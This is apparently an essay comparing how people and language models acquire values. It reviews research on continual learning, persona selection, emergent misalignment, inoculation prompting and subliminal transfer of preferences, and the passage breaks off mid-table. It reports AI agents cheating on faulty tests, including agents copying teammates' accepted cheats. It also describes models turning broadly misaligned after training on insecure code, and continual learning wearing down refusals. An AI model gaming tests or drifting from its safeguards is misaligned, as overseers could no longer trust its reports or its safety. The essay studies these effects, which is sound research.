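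Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers reproduces part of the loop, because the model can learn only from the replies it writes. If it admits ignorance in 1 per cent of its replies, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight replies will include an admission that the software can reward. Like the woman who avoids dogs, a model that has stopped trying something can't learn what would happen if it tried again.

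However, engineers choose the training questions, so a model that likes flattering people can't arrange to meet more people who enjoy flattery. It has somewhat more influence in long tasks, where what it does at one step determines what it sees at the next, but engineers choose each new task. A person can also deliberately choose situations that change what they learn, as when someone who wants to drink less stops meeting friends at the pub.

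Dupoux and colleagues regard this dependence on engineers as the main reason that AI systems don't learn on their own. They divide learning into two systems. System A learns by observing, as babies do when they get better at telling human faces apart and worse at telling monkey faces apart. System B learns by acting, as toddlers do when they work out how to walk. Observation makes it easier to predict what an action will do, and action brings new things to observe. Engineers separate the two systems in language models, using only System A in pretraining and System B in reward training.

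Their proposal adds System M, a controller that would take over the engineers' decisions. It would monitor signals such as surprise, uncertainty, pain and low energy, and use them to control what the system pays attention to and when it explores, learns and replays old experience. People seem to do much of this without instruction. Babies look longest at things that are neither too simple nor too complicated, and children learn more from people who have proved reliable.

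Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System M should be fixed from the start, as evolution largely fixed its equivalent in animals. They concede that this may seem extreme, since people also learn how to learn at school. They call the design a blueprint and have not built it. If someone built it, the design of System M would affect the machine's values for as long as it ran, because it would determine which experiences the machine learned from and whom it trusted.

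### Does it matter what comes first?

Some kinds of learning are much easier early in life. The best experimental evidence on social development comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began in 2000. They studied 136 children, aged about six months to two and a half years, who were living in Romanian institutions where a few staff looked after many children. They randomly assigned half to foster families that the project recruited and supported. The others stayed in the usual system, which later moved many of them to families too.

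Foster care helped. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others and 109 for local children who had never lived in an institution. At three and a half, 49 per cent of the foster children were securely attached to their caregivers, compared with 18 per cent of the others and 65 per cent of the local children.

The project also measured callous and unemotional traits, such as lack of guilt and indifference to other people's feelings, which are close to values. When the children were about 12, boys who had gone to foster families showed fewer of these traits than boys who hadn't. The difference seemed to depend on how the carers had responded when the boys were upset. Girls showed no such difference, which is a reason for some caution about the result.

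Age seemed to matter as well. Children who moved before 18 months had an average IQ of 94 at three and a half, compared with about 80 for those who moved after their second birthday. But although the researchers assigned families at random, they did not randomize the age at which children moved. Children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution, so the harm may have come from the length of the deprivation rather than its timing. The trial is therefore strong evidence that care matters, but weaker evidence that it has to come by a certain age.

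Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto found something similar in networks that recognise objects in pictures. They trained the networks on blurred pictures first and then switched to sharp ones. A network recovered if they switched early, but if they waited until after roughly the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, it never fully caught up, even with plenty of further training on sharp pictures. A network given 140 blurred passes before the switch misidentified more than 18 per cent of pictures, compared with about 6 per cent for one that had seen only sharp pictures. Blurring the pictures later in training did much less damage.

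The network has no biology, so sensitive periods can come from learning itself. But networks that started with upside-down pictures recovered fully. Starting with blur did more damage than starting with random noise, which suggests that learning the wrong details is worse than learning nothing useful.

It isn't clear which of these cases learning values resembles. If a model never learned to notice distress in pretraining, later rewards for kindness might have little earlier learning to build on, as with the blurred pictures. But an ordinary pretrained model already represents kind and cruel replies in detail, and post-training only has to change which of them it produces, which seems closer to turning the pictures the right way up.

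Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that early learning matters a great deal. They think developers teach values too late, after a model has learned to imitate every kind of author, so users can remove those values with a clever prompt or a little more training. They propose teaching values from the first token by rewriting the entire training corpus.

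In the new corpus, everything would happen to a single narrator. A novel would open with "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", followed by the first line, instead of appearing as bare text. A lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The material would progress from simple to difficult, starting with definitions of honesty, then historical cases of corruption, and ending with dilemmas in medicine and law. Aydin and colleagues hope this would tie a model's skills to its values so closely that it couldn't use one without the other.

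Aydin and colleagues accept that somebody would have to choose the values, and that customers may prefer a neutral model they can adapt. The rewriting would also be enormously expensive, so existing models would have to do it. The student model would then learn its values from a teacher model whose own values they consider superficial. They answer that the teacher can still behave well if nobody is trying to manipulate it.

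*Model Raising* reports no experiment and doesn't explain why the tie between skills and values should hold. The text loss would still reward the model only for predicting the next word. A model raised on the grandfather's conversations could learn to predict him very well, and later training could still teach it to use his knowledge of forestry without his kindness. The narrator may make the model's character more consistent without making it impossible to change.

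Some evidence supports the milder claim that it helps to start early. Aydin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Tomasz Korbak and others, in which automated scorers marked passages of pretraining text as acceptable or unacceptable. Small models learned to predict both kinds along with the marks, and the researchers then prompted them with the mark for acceptable text. This cut unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. Since the models still learned from the unacceptable text, this method may also avoid leaving a model ignorant of cruelty. But the experiment tested what small models wrote, such as offensive language, and provides little evidence about whether a large model's values would survive later pressure.

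### Notes instead of new weights

By late 2026, the memory companies had added to their leading models was mostly text. A model can save notes during a task and read them later, and chatbots can look up earlier conversations in a database. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had added a feature called dreaming, in which an agent reviews its recent work between tasks and saves what seems useful for later. Anthropic's research published in November explicitly follows the brain's division of labour. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes how Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder where they could write whatever they liked.

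The older Sonnet 3.7 wrote down nearly everything. After about ten thousand steps, it had 413 files totaling almost a million characters and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 wrote 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It mainly recorded what the screen couldn't show, such as strategies it had tried and rules it had set for itself. Fable 5 is a much stronger model in general, so its better notes may explain only part of its lead.

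In another test, Claude wrongly noted that a building on the west side of a mountain was on the east side. It therefore acted as if it had already crossed the mountain, fell off the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. When the researchers then let the model dream, it compared its notes with the exact record of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, it crossed the mountain and reached the next city in just under two thousand steps.

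The description of Anthropic's *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents* (2026), a conference talk, calls agents with these two features "self-learning systems". They do learn in the sense that past experience changes what they do, but their weights stay the same, so a new note works like an addition to the prompt. A rule such as "never trust this supplier" might last for months and guide many choices, which would make it resemble a value. But if someone deleted the file, the model would go back to its old behaviour at once, whereas a person who had learned to distrust the supplier would still do so after losing their notes.

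*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and longer inputs will make this kind of memory quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Other researchers want models whose weights change during use. Google's Titans design keeps the main network fixed but adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when the input is surprising. A related Google project, Nested Learning, is also inspired by the brain.

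Some commercial systems come closer to continual learning. In September 2025, the company behind the coding tool Cursor reported that it was updating its autocomplete model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted or rejected. The model therefore learned from use within hours rather than months, though it is specialised and its updates still go through the company's training software.

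Researchers disagree about how much the lack of continual learning matters. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Dwarkesh Patel's view that it is a serious obstacle to general intelligence. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that someone would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks larger systems with good enough workarounds will make the difference disappear. The progress with notes supports Lambert's view for useful work, but it doesn't show what would happen to a model's values if its weights kept changing.

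### Would a model's values survive?

Fixed weights protect a model from lasting changes by its users. People can talk it into bad behaviour during a conversation, but that behaviour doesn't carry over to anyone else's conversations. It could if every conversation changed the weights. According to Transformer, malicious users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones might make it forget its original training.

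*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites studies in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, much as the calm questions about medicines made the tiny network less cautious. Methods for preventing forgetting, such as replay, have mostly aimed to preserve skills, so a developer who used them might check that a model could still write code and fail to notice that it had become less honest.

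The Oxford Martin post gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from what satisfies its users. The assistant refuses a request for hacking tools, and the user replies that they need the tools to test their own company's security. This is usually true, but a criminal who tells the same story will also be satisfied if the assistant agrees, so it can't use satisfaction to tell the two apart. After thousands of such exchanges, it may hardly refuse at all. This can happen without anyone attacking the assistant, and safety tests done before its release would no longer apply to the changed model.

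Developers could try to slow the drift. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) gives a general form for the loss that a continually learning model might minimise:

loss = L + λR − γM

L measures how badly the model meets people's current preferences. R measures how far it has moved from earlier versions that its developers had approved, and M is an optional term for keeping or recalling past preferences. λ and γ set how much R and M count. If λ is very large, the model hardly changes and may keep its mistakes, but if λ is close to zero, the latest users can change it however they like. The formula doesn't show how to choose λ. The choice is partly a moral one, because developers will sometimes want a model's values to change as laws and customs change and people discover that they were wrong.

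People face the same trade-off, and most people's values keep changing in adulthood without shifting after every conversation. Slow learning in the neocortex and the replay of memories during sleep may help, as may people's choice of friends. People also give some people's opinions far more weight than others'. The coding assistant would have these protections only if its developers built them. It would interact with more strangers in a day than a person meets in a lifetime, and the simplest version would learn equally from all of them.

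The Oxford Martin post suggests separating the parts of a model that handle safety from the parts that learn, logging what the model learns, and testing it again whenever it drifts too far. Researchers might also monitor the internal features behind the model's refusals to detect damage before its behaviour changes. Nobody has fully developed these methods. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* warns that current alignment research assumes frozen weights, so continual learning could advance suddenly before researchers have the means to control it.

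## Why do models show human-like effects despite these differences?

Language models have no hunger or childhood and usually retain nothing from earlier conversations, but they still reproduce many effects that psychologists first found in people. They pair women's names with stereotyped words, shift their stated opinions to fit an essay they have just written, and copy teammates who cheat. This could happen in two main ways.

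One explanation is that people and models both absorb regularities from what they encounter, and some effects may follow from that alone. For example, the networks that started on blurred pictures never recovered. Their training data contained nothing about sensitive periods in childhood, so they can't have copied the effect from people.

The other explanation is inheritance. Models learn from text by people who already have the effect, so they can reproduce it without going through the learning process that produced it in people. If a dog once bit a woman, she may write about dogs with dread, and a model that learns to predict her writing can reproduce that dread without having experienced anything like the bite.

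An effect that comes from a principle humans and models share should also appear with invented material that nobody has written about, whereas one inherited from human text should follow what people have written, including their mistakes. Many effects probably have both sources, which makes them hard to classify.

### An author and its characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a detailed account of how inheritance might work. In one example, a story's main character, Linda, asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them wants. Pretraining on a lot of text like this teaches the model to write as many different characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. If this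 is right, the Assistant's traits explain most of what a chatbot does.

Some of the evidence is behavior that post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded but that is common in text by or about people and fictional machines. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a few words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a standard aim of dangerous AI in stories.

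Models' internal features also provide evidence for the theory. Many of the features that are active when a model writes as the Assistant are also active when it processes text about other characters, as Claude's emotion vectors are. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 per cent of features were new after post-training. They warn that current tools may find inherited features more easily than new ones, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

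### How bad code changes a model's character

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws, which the users hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives it as 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected and 6 per cent on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

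Persona selection explains human-like effects by treating each training example as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the Assistant being malicious, and that a malicious assistant would give flawed answers half the time and a helpful one 1 per cent of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability rises to about 5 per cent after one answer and 71 per cent after two. Real training has a much weaker effect, since most of the model's answers were still acceptable after 6,000 examples. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version of this idea, in which training only updates such probabilities, is too strong.

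Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They also found it when they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for inaccurate answers. A reward is only a number, so the model can't have copied its wider misbehaviour from the training answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have drawn on something the model already represented.

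They then looked for it with a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one they called the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, this feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed the misbehaviour. Further training on about 200 good examples also removed the misbehaviour, at least on the questions the researchers asked.

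One objection to persona selection is that it could have explained the opposite result equally well. Careless programmers who mean no harm write plenty of insecure code, so if the model had stayed harmless, a supporter could have said it had taken on the character of one. Supporters can reply that the flaws in this dataset often look deliberate, since the model had only a few lines to fill in and put a vulnerability there for no apparent reason. That seems a fair reply, but explaining a result afterwards is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting it.

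### The child who plays a bully

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour almost disappeared. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who is praised for playing a bully in a school play and learns to act, instead of learning to be a bully as a child praised for actual bullying would. In the calculation above, a helpful assistant and a malicious one are about equally likely to write flawed code when a user requests it, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

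Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. For the insecure code, they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it after training. This greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code. A similar-looking prompt that didn't describe the bad behaviour didn't have this effect.

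Tan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that doesn't require a character. Training gives only a small upward push to a token that already has a high probability. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Training then puts much less pressure on the model to change in general, because the prompt already produces the behaviour. The two explanations are compatible, since a prompt about an evil character may make bad code more probable because the model represents such characters. But the simpler explanation would work just as well for a habit unrelated to character, such as writing in capitals.

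Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained on the requested code can still give misaligned answers when ordinary questions look like the requests for teaching material, although the comparison with the school play suggests that a model is safe once the play is over. They told the model that they were preparing a class and that the purpose was legitimate, then asked, for example, what it thought about gender roles. GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, but almost never did so when asked the same questions without this framing. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent.

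Dubiński and colleagues trained models to answer personal questions as Hitler would, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" before the examples. Without the prompt, most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler. Some did when given the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but uses many of the same words. A child who had played a bully might slip back into the role on a stage, but probably not because a teacher told the class never to act like bullies. Training with the prompt seems to teach the model in which contexts to behave badly, but the model identifies those contexts partly by wording that would not mislead a person.

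### How much does the persona explain?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main pattern is similarity to the training examples, which explanations based on an evil persona miss. Before the bad training, the researchers measured how similarly a model represented each test question and the training examples. After it, the questions closest to the examples got the most evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead told ordinary models to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 in four models and averaged close to zero. Writing the same training content as code rather than advice cut the misbehaviour by about half.

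These results are strong evidence against a single evil character that takes over everywhere. They don't rule out a character that appears more readily in some places than in others, which is roughly what Dubiński and colleagues found. But if experimenters need the distance measure to predict where the character will appear, the idea of a character explains less.

Human-written text is another difficulty for this explanation. If bad advice is evidence about the speaker, it should be at least as good evidence when it comes from a person as when it comes from a machine. But Wang and colleagues found that human-written data produced broad misbehaviour only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, likewise conclude that a relevant topic isn't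 enough, and that the structure of the answers or the phrasing typical of models is important.

Nadaf's experiments support the persona account more directly. Nadaf compared the internal activity of one 14-billion-parameter model when prompts described the speaker as reckless or as cautious, keeping the words of the reply identical, and found a small set of directions that was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions throughout the bad training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding the directions to the model without the bad training made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. However, the blocked model didn't learn the narrow bad habit either, so the block may have prevented much more than a change of character. The model had also already been through post-training, so the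 experiment can't show that these directions came from pretraining.

Training on insecure code may also damage a model's ability to play any character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme answers 19 per cent of the time before extra training, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Its role-play became cruder in both cases, but more so with insecure code. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that persona selection does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

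### Does anything act besides the persona?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character accounts for everything a chatbot does. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could drop the role. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism for switching characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to change character whenever the user seemed bored. The system would then tend to hold the user's attention even if none of its characters aimed to.

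In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the model would calculate a probability with dice, and tails meant that it would write a program to poison a city's water supply. The model was writing as the user rather than the Assistant, and it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the model before post-training typically gave the two sides equal chances.

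So post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines. This might mean that the network itself has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which explanation is right, and they expect that much more reinforcement learning could make persona selection a less accurate description.

### Stereotypes that the model does not state

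In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for language models. The human version relies on how fast people sort items, which has no obvious equivalent in a chatbot, so Bai's team gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models looked unbiased on standard tests that ask about prejudice openly, but they paired names and words in stereotyped ways across all four categories. The models also made stereotyped decisions about pairs of people, such as suggesting that a woman study humanities and a man study science.

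This resembles a person who sincerely rejects sexism and still associates men with science. Both routes probably contribute. The stereotypes are in the text because people hold them, and a learner that tracks which words appear together will pick them up. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues found many of the human associations in simple word statistics from the web, without any post-training or character.

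The gap between open and hidden bias may have a different cause in models than in people. An annotator can easily mark down a reply that calls women bad at science, but no single pairing of "Julia" with "kitchen" looks wrong, so post-training has little chance to correct the association. In people, the gap may come from a real conflict between old associations and considered beliefs, or partly from weaknesses in the test. A similar pattern of scores therefore doesn't show that models have an unconscious mind at odds with a conscious one.

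### The essay about Putin

People who write an essay against their own views sometimes shift towards the position they argued for. The classic explanation is cognitive dissonance. In this theory, people feel discomfort when they act against their beliefs, and they reduce it by changing those beliefs. The theory predicts a larger change when people feel that they chose to write the essay.

In 2025, Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved towards the essay's position, and moved much further when the prompt gave it an apparent choice of which essay to write. The researchers suggested that the model has something that works like a human sense of self.

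Critics favour a simpler explanation. The essay was still in the model's input when it gave the ratings, and a program trained to continue text tends to continue it consistently. Persona selection explains the effect of choice without assuming any discomfort. Someone who freely chooses to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone who was told to, so a model that infers the writer's views from the text should give a higher rating when the choice was free. The change is also confined to the conversation, because the weights stay the same, so it isn't a new value in the sense used here.

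The human evidence is weaker than textbook accounts imply. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a classic version of the experiment with 4,898 people. Those who wrote against their own views changed their attitudes more than people who wrote about something neutral, but having a choice made no significant difference. GPT-4o therefore showed the textbook effect more clearly than people did. The comparison is rough because the topics and procedures differed, but the result is what we would expect if the model had learned how people are supposed to behave.

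### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on a social effect among about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents running this model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

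Agents could open a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted it, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. People also break rules more readily after seeing others do so, especially when nobody objects.

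Vaid suggests that the record may act as permission, or that it may show the agent how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The first explanation has good support, because adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. But 68 per cent is still very high, and even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw one cheated. Unlike a person who watches a colleague get caught and learns that cheating is risky, many of these agents seem to have learned mainly that it was possible.

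Warnings from an honest teammate worked better. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So not every language model copies a teammate, and differences in post-training may explain some of the variation between models.

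Seeing an accepted cheat had little effect beyond the same conversation. Agents that had seen one cheated on a second problem in that conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. A programmer who picked up the habit of cheating from colleagues might take it to the next job, but these agents' weights never changed.

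### Which stage of training sets a model's values?

If models inherit most of their values from text, pretraining should matter more than the feedback that follows. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, looked at this using white lies. Suppose a friend has baked a cake that deserves two stars out of five. A psychological model of politeness scores each possible remark as

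φ × informativeness + (1 − φ) × social value

where informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the friend will guess the true rating, social value is the number of stars the friend will infer on average, and φ is the weight on honesty. Say that "bad" gives the friend a 60 per cent chance of guessing two stars and an average guess of 1.6, while "good" gives a 5 per cent chance and an average of 4. With φ at 0.8, "bad" scores −0.09 and "good" −1.60, so the speaker is honest. With φ at 0.3, the scores are 0.97 and 1.90, and the speaker flatters.

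Murthy and colleagues inferred from language models' answers the weights on values such as honesty and kindness that would best explain them. They repeated this throughout training for eight combinations of two starting models, two sets of human or automated preferences, and two training methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of preference training. The starting model seemed to affect the final balance between honesty and kindness more than the preferences or training method did.

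That fits the idea that feedback mostly adjusts what is already there. But developers had already post-trained both starting models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so the lasting difference between them could come from that earlier feedback as well as from pretraining. The experiment also compared two fairly ordinary sets of preferences. Feedback that rewarded cruelty would presumably have made a much larger difference, as the experiments with bad advice suggest.

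### A preference hidden in numbers

One effect in models has no known human counterpart. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues used a prompt to give a model a preference for owls, then had it generate long lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. This training raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12 per cent to about 60 per cent. The same method could pass on the broad misbehaviour of a badly trained model.

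A tiny network with two weights, both starting at zero, shows how this is possible. Its liking for owls equals the second weight, and the number it writes equals the sum of the two. Training one copy of the network to like owls raises its second weight to 1, so the number it writes also rises to 1. Gradient descent then trains a second copy to write 1. Both weights contribute equally to the number, so both rise to 0.5, and the second copy gains half of the first copy's liking for owls.

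This works because the two copies use the same weights for the same things. In a network with a different starting point, the weight that helped produce the number might have nothing to do with owls. In Cloud's experiments, the preference generally didn't pass between models with different starting points. It also didn't pass when the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them, so the model wasn't reading a hidden message. Tan and colleagues found early signs that an inoculation prompt can block the transfer.

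As far as anyone knows, people can't learn from one another like this. Even identical twins don't share the detailed strengths of their brain connections, and a child who copies out her father's phone numbers won't pick up his taste in music. The result follows directly from gradient descent on shared weights, so a model can acquire a preference from data that looks completely unrelated to that preference. Neither route to human-like behaviour explains the result, since the numbers carry no meaning that a person could have put there.

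### How much of human morality comes from language?

Adults get many of their values from language as well as from experience. Most people who condemn genocide or insider trading have never witnessed either. A person may adopt a whole outlook from a religious text, a novel or a political argument. If most of an adult's values come from language, a model trained on language has had access to much of the same material, which makes its resemblance to people less puzzling.

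This explanation is more convincing for some values than for others. An adult and a model are in a similar position on insider trading, because both rely on what other people have written about who gets hurt and why it is unfair. But an adult judging whether it is wrong to hit a small child can also draw on having been small and having been hurt. The people with early damage to the prefrontal cortex didn't acquire ordinary values from their parents' explanations, which is a reason not to overestimate the role of language.

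Words may affect people by connecting new situations to feelings they already have. Someone who reads about a distant famine understands it partly because they have been hungry, and the article can change what they do for years. A model can learn from the same article that famine is terrible and that decent people send money. Whether it favours helping depends on the character that post-training selected and on which responses received high scores in training.

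## Which findings about people should be expected to hold for models?

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that researchers who want AI to have good values were neglecting their best evidence, which is how people form values. Theorists were asking how an idealised machine could come to care about something real, such as diamonds, though many people already do. Those people's genes, brains and childhoods turned fairly crude rewards into a lasting attachment, so there must be an explanation to find. Turner and Pope also expected advanced AI to form values more as people do within a lifetime than as those idealised machines would. Aydin and colleagues, who propose raising models like children, similarly argue that people are our only example of a generally intelligent organism that has been aligned.

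Critics replied that the causes of human kindness wouldn't carry over to AI. People have roughly equal power, so they need one another's goodwill, and they treat animals, which have little power, much worse. Evolution also shaped human feelings over a very long time, and an AI has no such past. Defenders answered that many parents love children who are entirely in their power, and that some people care deeply about animals. They added that people vary greatly in kindness, and that picking the kindest of a thousand takes about as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices (2¹⁰ is 1,024). They took this as a sign that whatever makes people kind could produce much more kindness.

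The existence of kind people proves that a learner can become kind, but it doesn't show which human features are responsible, and a language model may lack those features. Human evidence can still be useful when the mechanisms differ, because a machine can use the same principle with different parts. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll into a turn by changing the angle of their wing tips, and the brothers' aeroplane rolled by twisting its wings, without feathers or muscles. Nobody can determine at once whether all findings about people apply to models, but it is often possible to make progress on a single finding.

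### Five questions to ask of a finding

1. Is it firm in people? Babies' preference for helpers already fails here, since 37 laboratories together couldn't find it.
2. What mechanism produces it in people?
3. Does training contain that mechanism?
4. Could a model reproduce it from text alone?
5. Has anyone produced it in models by changing their training?

Similar behaviour in people and models can have different causes, so the mechanism matters. People generally think well of themselves, and models seem to as well. In one trial in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o assigned all the positive words to itself and all the negative ones to Google's Gemini. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked models to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 per cent of their answers, compared with 15 per cent for other companies' models.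 A person's self-regard develops through a lifetime of needs and relationships, whereas a model may only have learned to speak well of a name. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did, which general loyalty to their maker would not predict.

Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can be enough to produce it. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Lukas Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. A model trained on descriptions of a psychological effect may show the effect for the same reason.

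Shah and colleagues argue that a match between people and a single model shows at most that such a match is possible. Experiments that change the training are valuable because explaining the match requires comparing models that differ in a known way, such as in their training text, to find which difference makes the effect appear or vanish. Researchers also have to specify which model output corresponds to which human behaviour, because a model can match people on one measure but not on another.

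A well-established finding about people should hold for models if the mechanism that produces the effect in people is also present in training. If the mechanism is absent, a model may still show the effect in situations that resemble written descriptions of it. If training includes neither the mechanism nor such descriptions, there is little reason to expect the effect.

### A certificate for drawing

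One of the best-known findings about human values is that a reward can make people less interested in something they already enjoy. In the classic 1973 study, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett asked 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens to draw some pictures. One group agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate. Another got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and a third got nothing. A week or two later, the pens were among the toys available in the classroom, and observers recorded how much the children used them. Those who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who got nothing and 18 per cent for those who got the surprise.

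The study had only 51 children, but later research supports its result within limits. In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that people freely returned to an activity less often after being rewarded for doing it (d = −0.40) or for completing it (d = −0.36). Self-reported interest fell less than half as much, and praise had the opposite effect. Judy Cameron and colleagues objected that the harm is limited to tasks people already enjoy, and that rewards can increase interest in dull ones. The finding is therefore reasonably firm when people enjoy the activity and expect a material reward.

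Psychologists have two main explanations. A child may conclude from her own behaviour that she drew for the certificate, so she can't like drawing much. Or she may feel controlled, and lose interest because she wants to act by her own choice. Children who got a surprise certificate didn't lose interest, which suggests that the loss comes from expecting the reward rather than from getting it.

The arithmetic of reward training includes neither mechanism. Suppose a model chooses drawing 17 per cent of the time, and drawing scores 1 while every other activity scores 0. By Reflection AI's formula for how fast a habit spreads, five updates with a step size of 1 raise that share to 32 per cent. When the rewards stop, the weights stop changing and the share stays at 32 per cent, the opposite of what happened to the children who drew for a certificate.

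The model also normally isn't told that a reward is coming, since the score doesn't appear in its input. In this respect it resembles the children who were rewarded unexpectedly, and they didn't lose interest.

Developers could announce the reward by promising a certificate in the training prompts. If the promise already makes the model choose drawing 90 per cent of the time, the upward push from each choice of drawing shrinks from 0.83 to 0.1. Much of what the model learns may also apply only when a certificate is promised. The model's rate of choosing drawing without a promise should then rise less, but nothing in the update rule makes it fall.

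Inheritance from text gives a different prediction. If a model treats training examples as evidence about a character, as Marks and colleagues suggest, the promise changes what the drawing reveals. Suppose half of all characters are enthusiasts, who draw 90 per cent of the time with or without a promised award. The other half are indifferent, and draw 90 per cent of the time for an award but only 10 per cent of the time otherwise. One example of a character drawing then has these effects:

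| What the example shows | Probability that the character is an enthusiast | Predicted chance of drawing later with no award on offer |
|---|---|---|
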